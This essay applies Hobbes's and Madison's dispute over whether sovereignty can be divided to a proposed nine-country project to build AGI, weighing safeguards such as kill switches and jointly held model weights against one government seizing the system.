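# Can Supreme Power Be Shared? Hobbes, Madison, the World State and Superhuman AI

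## Supreme power, decisive assets and what it means to divide them

Political philosophers have long disputed whether several holders can share supreme power or whether one of them always turns out to have all of it. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in 1651 that it cannot be shared. The American statesman James Madison argued in 1788, and again in the 1830s, that it can be and that the United States was doing so. Their dispute bears on superhuman AI (AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including research and strategy) because some researchers want several governments to build and own such a system together.

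*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, sets out an unusually detailed plan of this kind. Its author calls the plan tentative and almost certainly wrong in its specifics. Nine countries would start the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already have arrangements for sharing secrets, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, on which the chip industry depends. They would agree to train no frontier models (the most capable models of the day) outside the project. The project would build AGI and eventually a superintelligence. Forethought defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that does essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than any human can. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, but major decisions would need two-thirds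 of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founding members. Half of the data centres would be in the United States.

Suppose the project succeeds, and the finished system is strong enough for whoever controls it to overpower all the other owners together. An American president then sends troops into the American data centres and locks the foreign partners out. The treaty forbids this, and eight governments protest. Forethought's plan includes two safeguards against such a seizure. It gives every founding government access to kill switches in the data centres. If the engineering allows, it also splits the encrypted model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) into parts, so that nobody can decrypt them until two-thirds of the founders agree. Whether these safeguards would work depends on what supreme power consists of and in what sense it can be divided.

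### Authority in law and control in fact

Sovereignty is supreme authority over a people or territory, which no superior can overrule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* distinguishes authority from coercive power, the ability to make people do what they otherwise would not. Authority is a right to command and be obeyed, and it comes from a source that people acknowledge, such as a constitution or a law of inheritance. A police chief has authority too, but is not sovereign because the chief answers to someone else. Sovereignty can cover some matters and leave out others. Hobbes wanted it to cover everything, whereas the members of the European Union govern their own defence and settle trade policy in common under EU law.

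A right to command does not guarantee that anyone obeys. Alexander Hamilton, Madison's ally in the campaign for the US Constitution, wrote in *Federalist 78* (1788) that the executive holds the sword and the legislature the purse, while judges have only their judgment and need the executive's help to make even that effective. This report uses "the final say" to mean the actual power to settle a dispute in a way no other body can reopen, whatever the written rules are. If a court declares an order void, but the president carries it out anyway and nobody can undo it, the court had the authority and the president had the final say.

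Hobbes knew this gap from the history of republics. He wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that assemblies in great danger hand the whole exercise of their power to a temporary dictator or protector, and that they have lost it this way more often than child kings have lost theirs to regents. An AI project with a governing board and a host country runs a similar risk, because the board has the authority but whoever can run or stop the machines has the final say when the partners fall out.

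Legal authority and actual power usually support each other, because soldiers and clerks can refuse an order they think unlawful. An AI system may have no such scruple and obey whoever its builders trained it to obey. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) therefore gives weight to the project's decision about whom the AI ultimately answers to, though that decision looks technical. The obvious candidate is the governing board, and a project that chose it would by default control its AGI and the later systems that the AGI builds.

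### What makes an asset decisive

A decisive asset is a resource whose sole controller could impose its will on everyone else combined. Most valuable resources give far less power than that. Chip makers need Dutch lithography machines to print the finest circuits, and Forethought lists threatening to withhold them as one way other countries might push the United States into a joint project. The Dutch government could use the machines to bargain, because withholding them would make American plans slower and more expensive, but it could not use them to give Americans orders.

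Whether an asset is decisive depends on what everybody else has. Artillery helped the kings of late medieval Europe defeat their feudal lords, an example the political scientist Alexander Wendt repeats in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003). The royal guns were close to decisive within the kingdom, but not against a neighbouring king who had guns of his own. Hobbes made the same point about numbers of men, writing that how many are enough for safety depends on "comparison with the enemy we fear". An AI system that would be decisive if nobody else had anything like it would still be valuable, but not decisive, if three rivals had its equal.

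A decisive asset may give its holder what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead, technological or other, large enough to allow complete world domination. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), Bostrom wrote that a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology might put one agency so far ahead that it could stop everyone else from catching up. Forethought thinks the first AGI project could reach that position if progress after AGI is fast, sustained and concentrated enough. If progress falls short of that, the nine governments' project is a very costly joint venture, with the kind of disputes that diplomats and lawyers handle routinely.

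### Four ways to divide power

Dividing power can mean any of four arrangements. One is to split functions between offices. A small company does this when one employee approves invoices and another sends the payments, so that neither can steal alone. Governments usually separate making laws, carrying them out and judging cases, but the separation has seldom been complete. Madison made this point in *The Federalist 47* (1788) to critics who thought the proposed US Constitution mixed the functions too much. The critics quoted the French theorist Montesquieu, whose model of liberty was Britain, where the king could veto any law but could not make one by himself. Madison concluded that Montesquieu objected only to the same people holding the whole power of two departments.

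Federations divide power by level of government. A driver in Ohio gets a driving licence from the state and a passport from the national government, and each government commands that driver directly within its own field. Madison thought this direct authority made the American system unusual. In an ordinary league the members' governments deal with one another, but Madison stressed in his letter to Nicholas P. Trist (1830) that the federal government acts on persons and things just as the states do.

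Joint control means that an asset can be used only if several parties agree. A traditional safe-deposit box, for example, opens with two keys, one held by the customer and the other by the bank. The box itself is not divided, but each party can prevent the other from opening it. Forethought's split weights work the same way. A kill switch is similar, since it lets a government stop the system without being able to run it.

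Lastly, several rivals may each hold an asset of their own. Two bakeries on one street have no agreement, and neither can veto what the other bakes, but each limits the other's prices because customers can cross the road. Countries with separate armies are in roughly the same position. Such rivals were separate holders from the start, so nothing has been divided between them.

An argument against one of these arrangements often doesn't apply to another. Hobbes argued that a ruler who gives away the army keeps the courts in vain, because nobody is left to enforce their judgments. This is a serious objection to splitting functions, which do depend on one another, but not to joint control, which keeps the functions together and only requires several people to agree before anyone uses them. Hobbes even allowed supreme power to rest with an assembly, provided that majority voting reduced its many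 wills to one. By that standard, the board of an AI project could be sovereign if its votes actually controlled the machines.

Hobbes did not object to rivals either, at least when the rivals were states. He thought sovereigns live with no common power above them. But he considered this far easier to bear than the same condition among individuals, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) explains, because each state still protects the work and livelihood of its own subjects. Anyone who quotes Hobbes in favour of a single world authority has to add a claim he did not make, for instance that a weapon has made states as easy to destroy as people are to kill.

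Evidence in favour of an arrangement transfers no better to AI. The branches of the American government have checked one another for more than two centuries, but they have different powers and need each other repeatedly. The president, for example, cannot pay an army without money that Congress votes. Partners in an AI project might need one another's chips, money and engineers only until the system works. Supporters of joint control would have to show what would replace that recurring need afterwards.

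A world state is a single body with a worldwide monopoly on the legitimate use of organised force, a definition Wendt adapts from the sociologist Max Weber. Arguments for such a state bear chiefly on the division of power among rivals, which it would end. Wendt thinks a world state is inevitable, but he adds that it could leave local politics alone, work through national armies under a common command, and do without one person at the top. Bostrom's "singleton", a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, is a wider idea that includes a democratic world republic as well as a dictatorship. So even if the logic of force does lead to one supreme body, functions and levels inside it may remain as divided as they are in the United States.

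### What could hold a division in place

Two companies that sign a contract can rely on a higher enforcer, a body above the parties that is strong enough to punish any of them for breaking the agreement. For companies, this is a court backed by police. The nine governments of the AI project would have no higher enforcer. Hobbes argued that adding one only moves the problem, because whoever enforces limits on a sovereign is the real sovereign and would need an enforcer in turn. This endless chain is the regress of enforcers.

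A check between equals is one office's legal power to block or punish another, combined with a motive to use it. In *The Federalist 51* (1788), Madison insisted on both. He wanted to tie each officeholder's ambition to the rights of the office, so that a senator who defends the Senate also defends their own career. A veto is therefore not a check in Madison's sense if its holder gains nothing by using it, however well it is drafted.

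A limit on power is self-enforcing if the power holder obeys it without an outside enforcer, because breaking it would leave them worse off. For example, a shopkeeper who depends on returning customers gives the right change even when no inspector is around. Hobbes, and later the English legal theorist John Austin, found the idea of a legally limited sovereign incoherent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on constitutionalism, Austin reasoned that law is a sovereign's command and nobody can command himself. That may be right about commands, but a self-enforcing limit works through the power holder's own interests and doesn't require a command.

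### Civil war and tyranny

Hobbes and Madison disagreed about remedies partly because they feared different things. Hobbes had lived through the English Civil War, and he thought the worst that governments commonly do to their people is hardly noticeable compared with the miseries of such a war. He blamed the war on a mistaken belief, held by most of England, that the King, the Lords and the Commons shared the supreme powers. He thought the people would never have split into armies without that belief. He therefore argued for one supreme power, undivided and unlimited, held by either a man or an assembly.

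Madison's main fear was the concentration of power. He helped draft the US Constitution in 1787, and in the *Federalist* essays defending it the next year, he called the gathering of all powers in the same hands "the very definition of tyranny", whether an elected body or a hereditary king held them. Hobbes, by contrast, wrote that "tyranny" is just what people call a monarchy they dislike.

Madison faced the question again in old age, when South Carolina's politicians claimed that the state could annul federal laws within its borders and even leave the Union. He replied in 1830 that the Constitution had divided sovereignty itself between the Union and the states, and he repeated the claim in his essay *Sovereignty* (1835). He also conceded that some tribunal must decide where the line between them runs, which a follower of Hobbes would take as an admission that the tribunal is sovereign.

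Neither Hobbes nor Madison relied on good character. Hobbes thought promises without a sword behind them were only words, and Madison remarked that if men were angels, no government would be necessary. Neither would have told nine governments to trust one another with a decisive asset. Hobbes would have looked for the one body with the final say, and Madison for partners with the means and the motive to resist any one of them that tried to take sole control.

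Forethought wants something from each tradition. It wants a temporary monopoly on building AGI, to prevent a race between competitors, and no single country in control of the result, to prevent a dictatorship. Can several parties share a power that rests on a decisive asset, or does one of them always have the final say? And which tradition better describes the governance of AI, both in the plans for superhuman systems and in the arrangements governments and companies use for frontier models in 2026?

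## Hobbes's case that supreme power cannot be divided

Hobbes built on a doctrine that the French jurist Jean Bodin published in 1576. Medieval writers had used "sovereign" for whoever had the highest say on a particular matter, so one territory could contain many sovereigns. As Curran explains in *Hobbesian Sovereignty and the Rights of Subjects* (2019), a baron was sovereign in his own barony, and only God was sovereign over everything.

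Bodin wanted marks that would distinguish a true sovereign from a powerful subject. The chief mark was the power to make law for everyone without anyone's consent. He also listed making war and peace, appointing the highest officers of state, hearing final appeals, pardoning convicts, receiving oaths of loyalty, coining money and levying taxes. He thought the power to make law contained all the rest, because whoever can make any law can forbid others to declare war or collect taxes.

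In *Of the Different Kinds of Commonwealth*, Bodin imagined a country that divides the sovereign's powers. The people appoint officers and grant pardons, the nobles make the laws and decide on war, and a prince hears final appeals and receives everyone's oath of loyalty. The nobles could then forbid the oaths, and the prince could forbid everyone to obey the nobles. Bodin thought only "an appeal to arms" would show which of them had the final authority. He added that there had been no secure peace in Denmark since its king had to share power with the nobility.

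The example works only if each power is unlimited. If laws about oaths lie outside the nobles' power, the nobles have no right to forbid oaths, but someone must then keep them within their limits. Hobbes took up that problem, and he also closed a gap in Bodin's account. Bodin held that no king could tax at will, yet he counted the king of England, who needed Parliament's consent for new taxes, as a full sovereign. Hobbes thought a king in that position was in serious danger.

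### Three arguments from *Leviathan*

In *Leviathan*, Hobbes makes his case in chapters 17 to 19 and chapter 29, without numbering his premises. His argument that the powers depend on one another goes roughly like this:

1. People set up a supreme power to have peace at home and defence against enemies abroad.
2. Peace and defence require several powers at once, chiefly to judge disputes, command the armed forces, raise money and control what people are taught.
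3. Each of these powers fails without the others.
4. So a body that holds only some of them cannot give people peace and defence.
5. So one body must hold them all.

For Hobbes, the courts depend on the militia (his word for the armed forces), and the militia depends on taxes, because soldiers need pay and food. If a ruler gives away the power to raise money, Hobbes wrote, the militia too is "in vain". He did allow a ruler to give away lesser powers, such as coining money or managing the estates of orphaned heirs. Bodin, by contrast, had insisted that no subject should ever have the right to coin money. Hobbes's test was whether the ruler could still protect people without that power, which gives a reason for each power on the list.

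Hamilton agreed that courts are helpless without the executive, but he still wanted the two kept separate. One power can depend on another without the same person holding both. To get from step 4 to step 5, Hobbes has to add that separate holders will at some point refuse to help one another, and that the refusal will be disastrous. He had Charles I in mind when he compared a ruler who cannot get money to a patient with a fever. Such a ruler struggles for small sums by "stratagems of law" and in the end must break through the obstruction or die. Charles had spent the 1630s governing without Parliament and stretching an old coastal levy, ship money, to the inland counties. When war with the Scots made this impossible in 1640, he had to summon Parliament. His dependence on Parliament weakened him in an emergency, as Hobbes feared, but it also forced him to negotiate, which an admirer of divided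 power would count in favour of dividing it.

Hobbes's argument about the missing judge doesn't rely on emergencies:

1. Two holders of supreme power will sooner or later disagree about what one of them may do.
2. If a third body can settle the disagreement, that body is supreme and the two holders are not.
3. If no third body can settle it, each holder has only its own judgement and its own strength.
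4. Disagreements between parties in that position end in fighting.
5. So two holders cannot share supreme power and stay at peace.

He made this point about a king who accepts the crown on conditions. If some subjects claim that the king has broken the conditions and he denies it, there is no judge to settle the dispute, so "it returns therefore to the sword again". Hobbes thought that sharing power by subject matter fails in the same way. If a church decides what is sinful while the king decides what is illegal, the church in practice makes law, since people who fear hell will obey it. Somebody then has to decide where religion stops and politics begins, and whoever decides that rules both. The regress of enforcers also starts at step 2.

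Curran separates Hobbes's practical arguments, that division leads to faction and war, from his conceptual one, that supreme authority by definition has no equal. The conceptual argument is not enough on its own, because someone could accept the definition and answer that a country may have no supreme authority, only several authorities that nobody can overrule in their own fields, as in the Middle Ages. Hobbes would reply with step 4, that such a country ends in civil war, which is a claim about how people behave.

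One of his own examples counts against that claim. William the Conqueror had sworn not to infringe the liberty of the Church, and a century later the Pope backed Archbishop Thomas Becket against Henry II. Hobbes concluded that foreigners will always help to hold a ruler to such promises. The quarrel was about who should try clergymen accused of crimes, and no judge had authority over both king and pope. Becket was killed in 1170. But the quarrel ended in a settlement in which Henry gave up most of his claim, and royal and church courts then worked side by side for some three centuries. Henry VIII finally put himself at the head of the Church, so a follower of Hobbes can say that force did decide in the end, but by then the two systems of courts had coexisted for longer than the United States has existed.

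The argument from the militia is the shortest of the three:

1. An army is strong because its soldiers act together under one command.
2. Whoever has that command can overcome any other person or body in the country.
3. So nobody can force the commander to obey, and the commander can force everybody else.
4. So the commander is sovereign, whatever the law says.

Hobbes wrote that command of the militia makes its holder sovereign "without other institution", meaning that no grant or ceremony is needed. He therefore wanted the sovereign to remain supreme commander over any general. The claim depends on the army being a decisive asset, so it would apply equally to any other decisive asset. It does not apply to a country with several comparable armies, or with none.

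Step 3 also assumes that soldiers obey their legal commander. Hobbes knew that they may not. He wrote that Julius Caesar won the affections of his army and so made himself master of both the Senate and the people. Actual command belongs to whoever the soldiers will follow, which depends partly on who they think has the right to command them.

### The quarrel over the militia in 1642

A dispute over command of the armed forces led directly to the English Civil War. A rebellion broke out in Ireland in October 1641, and both Charles I and Parliament wanted an army to put it down. Many members feared that Charles would use the army against them, and in January 1642 he came to the House of Commons with armed men to arrest five of its leaders. Parliament then drew up a bill to put the county militias under commanders it trusted. Charles refused his assent, but in March Parliament issued the measure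 as an ordinance, which it said was binding anyway. Charles answered with commissions of his own, so men in some counties received contradictory orders to muster, and by August the country was at war.

Each side claimed that the law supported it, and nobody could give a ruling that both would accept. Parliament even claimed to be acting by the king's authority while it resisted his person. According to van Apeldoorn's *On the person and office of the sovereign in Hobbes' Leviathan* (2019), Hobbes agreed with the royalists that the king's authority cannot be separated from his person.

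Parliament won the war but did not keep control of its own army. In December 1648 soldiers turned away the members they objected to, and in 1653 Oliver Cromwell, the army's commander, threw out the rest. According to Hanover College's *Thomas Hobbes (1588-1679)*, the authority of the new republic ultimately rested on the coercive power of Cromwell's army. This is strong evidence for the militia argument, because Cromwell had the final say even though Parliament had the legal title to command.

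Hobbes's explanation of the war, that the English had come to believe their government was divided, is less convincing. Kings and parliaments had shared the making of laws and the granting of taxes since the fourteenth century. For most of that time they did not have to settle who would control a standing army, because England did not have one. In 1641 England needed an army, and neither side felt safe if the other commanded it. Partners who agree to share control of a superhuman AI before building it might likewise find the agreement easy to keep until the AI exists.

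### What Hobbes allowed

For Hobbes, the sovereign can be a monarch or an assembly of some or all of the citizens, and its power is the same in either case. He preferred a monarch for practical reasons. A monarch can take advice in secret and cannot disagree with himself, whereas an assembly can reverse today what it decided yesterday because a few members are absent.

A sovereign can also delegate almost any task, and many kings are in fact delegates. Hobbes argued that if somebody else has the right to choose an elected king's successor, they had the sovereignty all along and the king is their minister. If nobody has that right, the elected king was a full sovereign from the start and must name an heir to prevent a war after his death. A king whose power is limited is not supreme either, because whoever can limit him has greater power. Bodin had read the constitutions of his own day in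 the same way, classing the Doge of Venice and the German Emperor, despite their splendid titles, as presiding officers of aristocracies.

So a constitution with several offices is consistent with Hobbes's argument, provided that one body could take back the others' powers. He objected only to offices that hold their powers independently. He described a country in which an assembly controls the money, one man commands the army, and laws need the consent of both and of a third body. He wrote that people call this mixed monarchy, but that it is really "three independent factions". The closest comparison he could offer from nature was a man he had seen with another man growing out of his side.

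### If votes can unite an assembly, why not rules?

Sovereign assemblies are a problem for Hobbes's argument. In *De Cive* (1642), he insisted that a crowd is many bodies rather than one, each with a will of its own. An assembly is also a crowd, and it has one will only because its members follow a rule that the majority's decision counts as everybody's. Hobbes justified this rule by arguing that unless the majority's votes are taken to include all the others, the members "have come together in vain". But "a bill becomes law if the king, the Lords and the Commons all agree" is also a rule. If one rule can make a single will out of four hundred men, it is hard to see why another cannot make one out of three offices.

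Hobbes could answer that majority voting always produces a decision, while three offices can block one another. Yet a vote can tie, and when a bill fails in an assembly, the old law stands, just as it does after a royal veto. His answer is stronger for money than for laws, because an old law stays in force when nobody agrees on a new one, but an army without a new grant of money disbands. Hobbes himself wrote that mixed monarchy is dangerous sometimes for lack of good laws and most often for lack of "nourishment", meaning money. A constitution could meet this worry with a rule that last year's taxes continue until the offices agree on new ones.

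Hobbes could also say that people who write fixed rules cannot foresee everything. In his telling, the people of Athens once bound themselves by a single rule, that anyone who proposed renewing the war for the island of Salamis would be put to death. Solon, the Athenian lawgiver, had to feign madness and make the proposal in verse. Otherwise, Hobbes thought, Athens would have had an enemy permanently at its gates. The story is a good argument against rules that nobody can change, but a weaker one against rules that offices can change by acting together. The Athenians also got around their rule without a civil war.

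The best answer is that an assembly can vote on whether an earlier vote was valid, while two offices that read the constitution differently cannot settle their dispute by a vote. That advantage disappears when members disagree about who belongs to the assembly. Soldiers settled that question for Parliament in 1648. Hobbes admitted that disagreement within an assembly can lead to civil war.

The puzzle therefore makes Hobbes's case a matter of degree. Any rule for combining wills works as long as the people with weapons accept its results, and majority voting is easier to apply than most. Noel Malcolm writes in *Thomas Hobbes* (2016) that Hobbes denied that people are ruled by a constitution but accepted the need for rule through one. A sovereign assembly, for example, needs a voting rule to make decisions when its members disagree.

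### Sparta, Rome and the Holy Roman Empire

Sparta had two kings, who led its armies, and five ephors, magistrates whom the citizens elected each year. Hobbes said the ephors were sovereign and the kings just had the privilege of command. This seems to conflict with his claim that command of the army makes its holder sovereign. He could reply that the kings were only generals, since the ephors could recall a king and try him. The arrangement lasted for centuries, until King Cleomenes III returned from a campaign in 227 BC with loyal troops, had most of the ephors killed and abolished the office. Hobbes's militia argument explains how the arrangement could end, but not why so many earlier kings who commanded armies had submitted to the ephors.

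Hobbes's main example of divided power was Rome. Because the Republic acted in the name of "The Senate and People of Rome", he wrote, neither the Senate nor the people claimed the whole power. He blamed this for the violence around the reforming tribune Tiberius Gracchus and for the civil wars from Marius and Sulla to Pompey and Caesar. But by the traditional date of its founding, the Republic was more than 350 years old when Gracchus died in 133 BC. Bodin had also used Rome to argue the opposite, that it was an ordinary popular state with an undivided sovereign, because the Senate's decisions had no force unless the people confirmed them or their tribunes agreed. Hobbes himself treated the Roman people as a sovereign assembly elsewhere, in his chapters on how a commonwealth begins and what kinds there are.

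If Hobbes's followers can call the Roman Republic undivided when it conquers the Mediterranean and divided when it collapses, no historical case could count against his theory. If they reply that someone always had the final say, they should be able to name that person or body before the crisis, since winning it doesn't show that the winner had the final say all along.

The Holy Roman Empire, the union of several hundred German territories under an elected emperor, is the hardest case to reconcile with Hobbes's argument. Bodin called it an aristocracy of princes. The German jurist Samuel Pufendorf agreed with Hobbes that a properly formed state needs a single supreme will, but concluded in 1667 that the Empire wasn't such a state. It was neither a kingdom nor a league of independent states, so he called it an irregular body, something like a monster. Pufendorf meant this as a criticism, but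 he was conceding that political bodies without one supreme will exist.

The Empire lasted another 139 years. Its courts and its assembly, the Diet, could sometimes discipline a member. In 1719 troops from Hanover and Brunswick entered Mecklenburg on the Emperor's orders to protect the local nobles from their duke, whom an imperial court later suspended from government. Stronger members could resist. The Diet voted to act against Frederick the Great of Prussia in 1757, and Frederick routed its army and the French troops fighting beside it at Rossbach. So the Emperor and Diet had the final say over Mecklenburg but not over Prussia, and no single body had it everywhere.

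Hobbes could answer that the Empire was never one state. Its larger princes would then have been sovereigns with no power above them, a condition he thought states could live in. This is reasonable for Prussia but doesn't fit Mecklenburg, whose duke lost his government to a court outside his duchy. The Empire was also a poor protector by Hobbes's own standard, since it could not keep the peace between Austria and Prussia, and Napoleon forced its end in 1806. The three cases suggest that divided authority can last for centuries while no member has a decisive asset, and that it breaks where one member gets an army the others cannot match.

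### A sovereign who sleeps

Some modern readers think Hobbes had a better reply available. Bodin had already distinguished the form of a state from the form of its government, so a monarchy could be governed democratically if the king gave offices to people of every rank. Hobbes took the idea further in *De Cive*, where he compared a sovereign people to a king who appoints a vizier, or chief minister, to rule for him and then goes to sleep. The historian Richard Tuck (2016), in the *Preface* to *The Sleeping Sovereign*, calls this one of the first full accounts of democracy after the ancient republics disappeared. On this account, the people can decide who rules and on what general terms, then leave all the governing to others.

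On this reading, presidents, parliaments and courts can check one another because they divide only the work of government. The people remain the single sovereign and occasionally act by voting in a referendum. Hobbes could then accept nearly every modern constitution, but it's not clear what would be left of his case against division. Sandra Field's *A Puzzle for Hobbes's Conception of Political Unity* (2020) discusses Kinch Hoekstra's view that sovereignty fades into the background in this way, leaving little practical difference between Hobbes and the defenders of mixed government.

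Field rejects that conclusion. The sleeping sovereign is missing from *Leviathan*. Tuck would attribute this to political caution, but Field thinks Hobbes had found a fault in the idea. Field (2014), in *Hobbes and the Question of Power*, argues that the early Hobbes treated a sovereign's power as an entitlement it held because subjects had promised to obey, and that the later Hobbes separated this entitlement from the actual capacity to get things done, which comes from people's daily habits of obedience. Suppose the people wake up and vote for something the government dislikes. Some of the soldiers and clerks who have taken the government's orders for years will keep taking them, and the result may be civil war. Or the people may foresee trouble and avoid putting awkward questions to the vote, in which case they are hardly supreme.

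In *On Sandra Leonie Field*, an online colloquium about Field's work, Justin Steinberg objects that an unused power is still a power. A driver whose car is rolling downhill at the right speed controls it without touching the pedals, because the driver could brake. Field grants the point about the driver. We credit drivers with the power to brake because we expect the brakes to work, and we have much less reason to expect a whole government to yield.

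I think Field has the stronger argument about any sovereign that sleeps long and rules through people with interests of their own, because a vizier, unlike brakes, might profit from failing. But the objection doesn't apply to all delegation, since a sovereign who wakes often, pays the soldiers and replaces their officers keeps up the habit of obedience. The governing board of an AI project would likewise have to give the engineers orders often enough for them to get used to obeying it.

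## Whether every limit on power needs a higher enforcer

Hobbes thought it was unavoidable that a king can dismiss his vizier but nobody can dismiss the king. Chapter 29 of *Leviathan* lists the doctrines that ruin states, and one of them is that the sovereign must obey the civil laws. Hobbes objected that putting the laws above the sovereign also puts "a judge above him, and a power to punish him". That judge would be a new sovereign, who would need a third sovereign to punish him, "and so continually without end".

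His point in chapter 19 about limited kings is a shorter version, because the search for the sovereign stops after one step, at the assembly that can limit the king. The chapter 29 version is for people who don't want it to stop there and would like to limit the assembly as well. Together they make one argument:

1. A limit on a ruler is real only if some superior can punish the ruler for breaking it.
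2. A ruler with a superior is not sovereign, because the superior is.
3. The superior's power is itself either limited or unlimited.
4. If it is unlimited, supreme power has no limits after all.
5. If it is limited, then by premise 1 the superior has a superior too, and premise 3 applies again.
6. No state can contain an endless line of superiors.
7. So every state has somebody whose power is unlimited.

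Premise 1 combines two claims, that somebody must be able to punish the ruler and that whoever can do so stands above the ruler. Hobbes relied on both in chapter 20, where he wrote that anyone who wants to reduce sovereign power must submit to whatever power can limit it, "that is to say, to a greater". The chain of enforcers starts only if we accept premise 1. Once we do, adding another enforcer of any kind only lengthens the chain, even if the enforcer is an AI system, since either somebody controls the system or it rules.

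### Rulers need people who obey

Hobbes believed that God's power over people is natural and irresistible, and that human beings are too equal for any of them to have such power by nature. The philosopher Joshua Cohen explains in *Getting Past Hobbes* that people therefore have to construct a sovereign's power by putting their own strength under the sovereign's command.

In *The failure of Hobbes's social contract argument* (1987), the American philosopher Jean Hampton does not dispute Hobbes's premises but argues that his case for unlimited power doesn't follow from them. Hobbes admitted that nobody can give up the right of self-defence. Subjects who keep that right will stop obeying when obedience threatens their lives, so the ruler's power lasts only as long as they choose to supply it. According to *Hampton's justificatory strategy* (1993), a critical study of Hampton's theory, the ruler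 then resembles an agent whom the subjects employ more than a master who owns them. The ruler's power therefore has a limit, but the people who enforce it are below the ruler, contrary to premise 1.

Hobbes's best reply is that subjects supply power together but can withdraw it only one at a time. In *Critical Notice*, a review of Hampton's book, Zenzinger describes two people, A and B, who must each decide whether to submit to a ruler. A does best if both submit. The worst outcome for A is to hold out alone, because A would then face the ruler and B together. If B holds out, A still prefers to submit. So A submits whatever B does, and B reasons the same way.

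Subjects would have to refuse together, and each has a reason to let others take the risk. *Contemporary Hobbesian Contractarianism*, a dissertation on Hampton and two other modern Hobbesians, finds that such collective action problems recur throughout their theories. If the subjects overcame these problems by meeting regularly and voting on when to disobey, Hobbes would call them a sovereign assembly and the ruler their minister. On this view, subjects can't limit a ruler without organising, and organising makes them sovereign in his place.

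But a group can be more powerful than a helpless crowd without being a sovereign assembly. Zenzinger notes that a ruler needs a "punishment cadre", people willing to catch criminals and police the streets, who are far fewer than the population. In August 1991 the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB, the security service, joined a coup against President Mikhail Gorbachev. Officers of the KGB's own assault unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. The officers restrained the men above them by refusing to act, though they had no assembly and didn't govern the Soviet Union afterwards.

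Hampton is therefore right that power can be limited without a superior to enforce the limit. But the limit is unreliable. Nobody knew in advance what the officers would refuse to do, and a ruler who could replace them with obedient machines would have less to fear.

### Divided governments that last

Gregory Kavka, another American philosopher, accepted Hobbes's case for having a state but not his case for an absolute one. In *Hobbesian Moral and Political Theory* (1986), he argued that limited and divided government can be stable. If he is right, premise 1 must be wrong, probably because it assumes that whoever can punish a ruler is the ruler's superior. The American Senate can remove a president from office after a trial, but it can't command troops. It has power over the president in one matter, and the president has power over senators in others, such as vetoing their bills.

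Hobbes drew a similar distinction when he denied that the greater importance of souls over bodies places the Pope above kings. The European Hobbes Society's *On David Dyzenhaus*, a discussion of a book on Hobbes and the rule of law, quotes his comparison of a saddler with a rider. The saddler's craft serves the rider's, but it doesn't follow that saddlers are the riders' subjects. By the same reasoning, the senators' power to judge a president doesn't make him the Senate's subject.

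Cohen builds the strongest Hobbesian case against dividing power. People who are willing to live peacefully might still fight, either out of pride or greed or because they can't be sure that their neighbours will keep the peace. An overwhelming public power deals with both problems. Dividing that power makes it less overwhelming, so a farmer who doubts that anyone will punish his neighbour buys a gun, which alarms the neighbour. And when the offices disagree, citizens take different sides or feel no firm loyalty to any of them. Cohen's Hobbes can admit that a divided government may last a long time in good conditions, but he expects it to break under strain.

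This reply keeps Hobbes's recommendation but gives up the regress as a proof that limited supreme power is impossible. In Cohen's version, limited supreme power is only more dangerous. Cohen points out that danger alone isn't enough reason to reject an arrangement, since Hobbes himself held that life always has its inconveniences. Hobbes therefore has to show that unlimited power is safer overall, and Cohen concludes that it isn't, with the abuses of unlimited rulers in mind.

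Hobbes did not want to settle the question by looking at existing states. If people all over the world built their houses on sand, he wrote in chapter 20, it would not follow that they ought to. But in the same passage he claimed that in countries that had lasted long and fallen only to foreign enemies, the subjects had never disputed the sovereign's power. He also used the English Civil War as evidence against divided government, so by the same reasoning long periods of peace under divided government must count in its favour.

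### Limits without a punishment

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart questioned whether a limit on power needs a punishment at all. In *Sovereign and Subject*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he criticized the doctrine that behind every legal system stands a sovereign whom most people habitually obey and who habitually obeys nobody. Hart imagined a king, Rex, whose people accept a rule that no law of his is valid if it allows imprisonment without trial. If Rex issues such a law anyway, he breaks no duty and nobody punishes him, but the courts treat the law as void.

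Hart called this kind of limit a legal disability. Similarly, an Englishman who signs his will without witnesses commits no offence, but the will has no effect. Rex's power is limited even though he habitually obeys no one. For Hart, the limit is part of the rule that makes Rex king.

The rule exists because people accept it as a standard and criticise anyone who departs from it. Most citizens of a modern state know little about who may make laws and how, so Hart thought it enough that judges, legislators and other officials accept the rule while everyone else obeys the resulting laws.

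Even an absolute monarch needs a rule like this, because he will die. On the day Rex's son takes over, nobody has yet formed a habit of obeying him, but his first order is normally law, so people must already have accepted a rule of succession. Hobbes gave the living king the right to choose his heir, which he called an "artificial eternity of life" for the state. But a dead king can't punish anyone who ignores his choice, so for at least one day in each reign, Hobbes's system depends on a rule that no sovereign enforces.

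Cohen says Hart's argument weakens Hobbes's position much less than Austin's. The argument answers Austin's logical objection to a legally limited sovereign, but Hobbes was more worried about what would happen in practice. If Rex has a critic locked up without trial and the court declares the order void, the jailer has to choose whom to obey. If he sides with Rex, the critic stays locked up and Rex has the final say.

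Hart could accept all of this, since the rule he describes lasts only as long as officials share it. The jailer opens the cell because he expects other jailers, the police and the judges to treat the order as void too. Their joint refusal may well frighten Rex, so fear can help keep him within his limits. But none of these officials is his superior, and together they can't make laws or appoint another king. So Premise 1 fails for a ruler whose officials share the rule and act on it, but it describes the situation well once they stop.

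### Who decides what the rules mean?

Officials who accept the same rule may still disagree about what it requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constitutionalism* gives the example of Regina, a queen with every power except that of making laws about religion. She orders all shops to close on Sundays, saying people need a day of rest. Her critics think this is a law about religion, but Regina decides whether it is. The encyclopedia quotes Bishop Hoadly, who preached before the King in 1717 that whoever has the ultimate authority to interpret the laws is the true lawgiver. A case under Charles I had already shown how an interpreter can remove a limit. When a subject refused to pay ship money, twelve judges who held their posts at the King's pleasure heard the case, and in 1638 they found for the King by seven to five.

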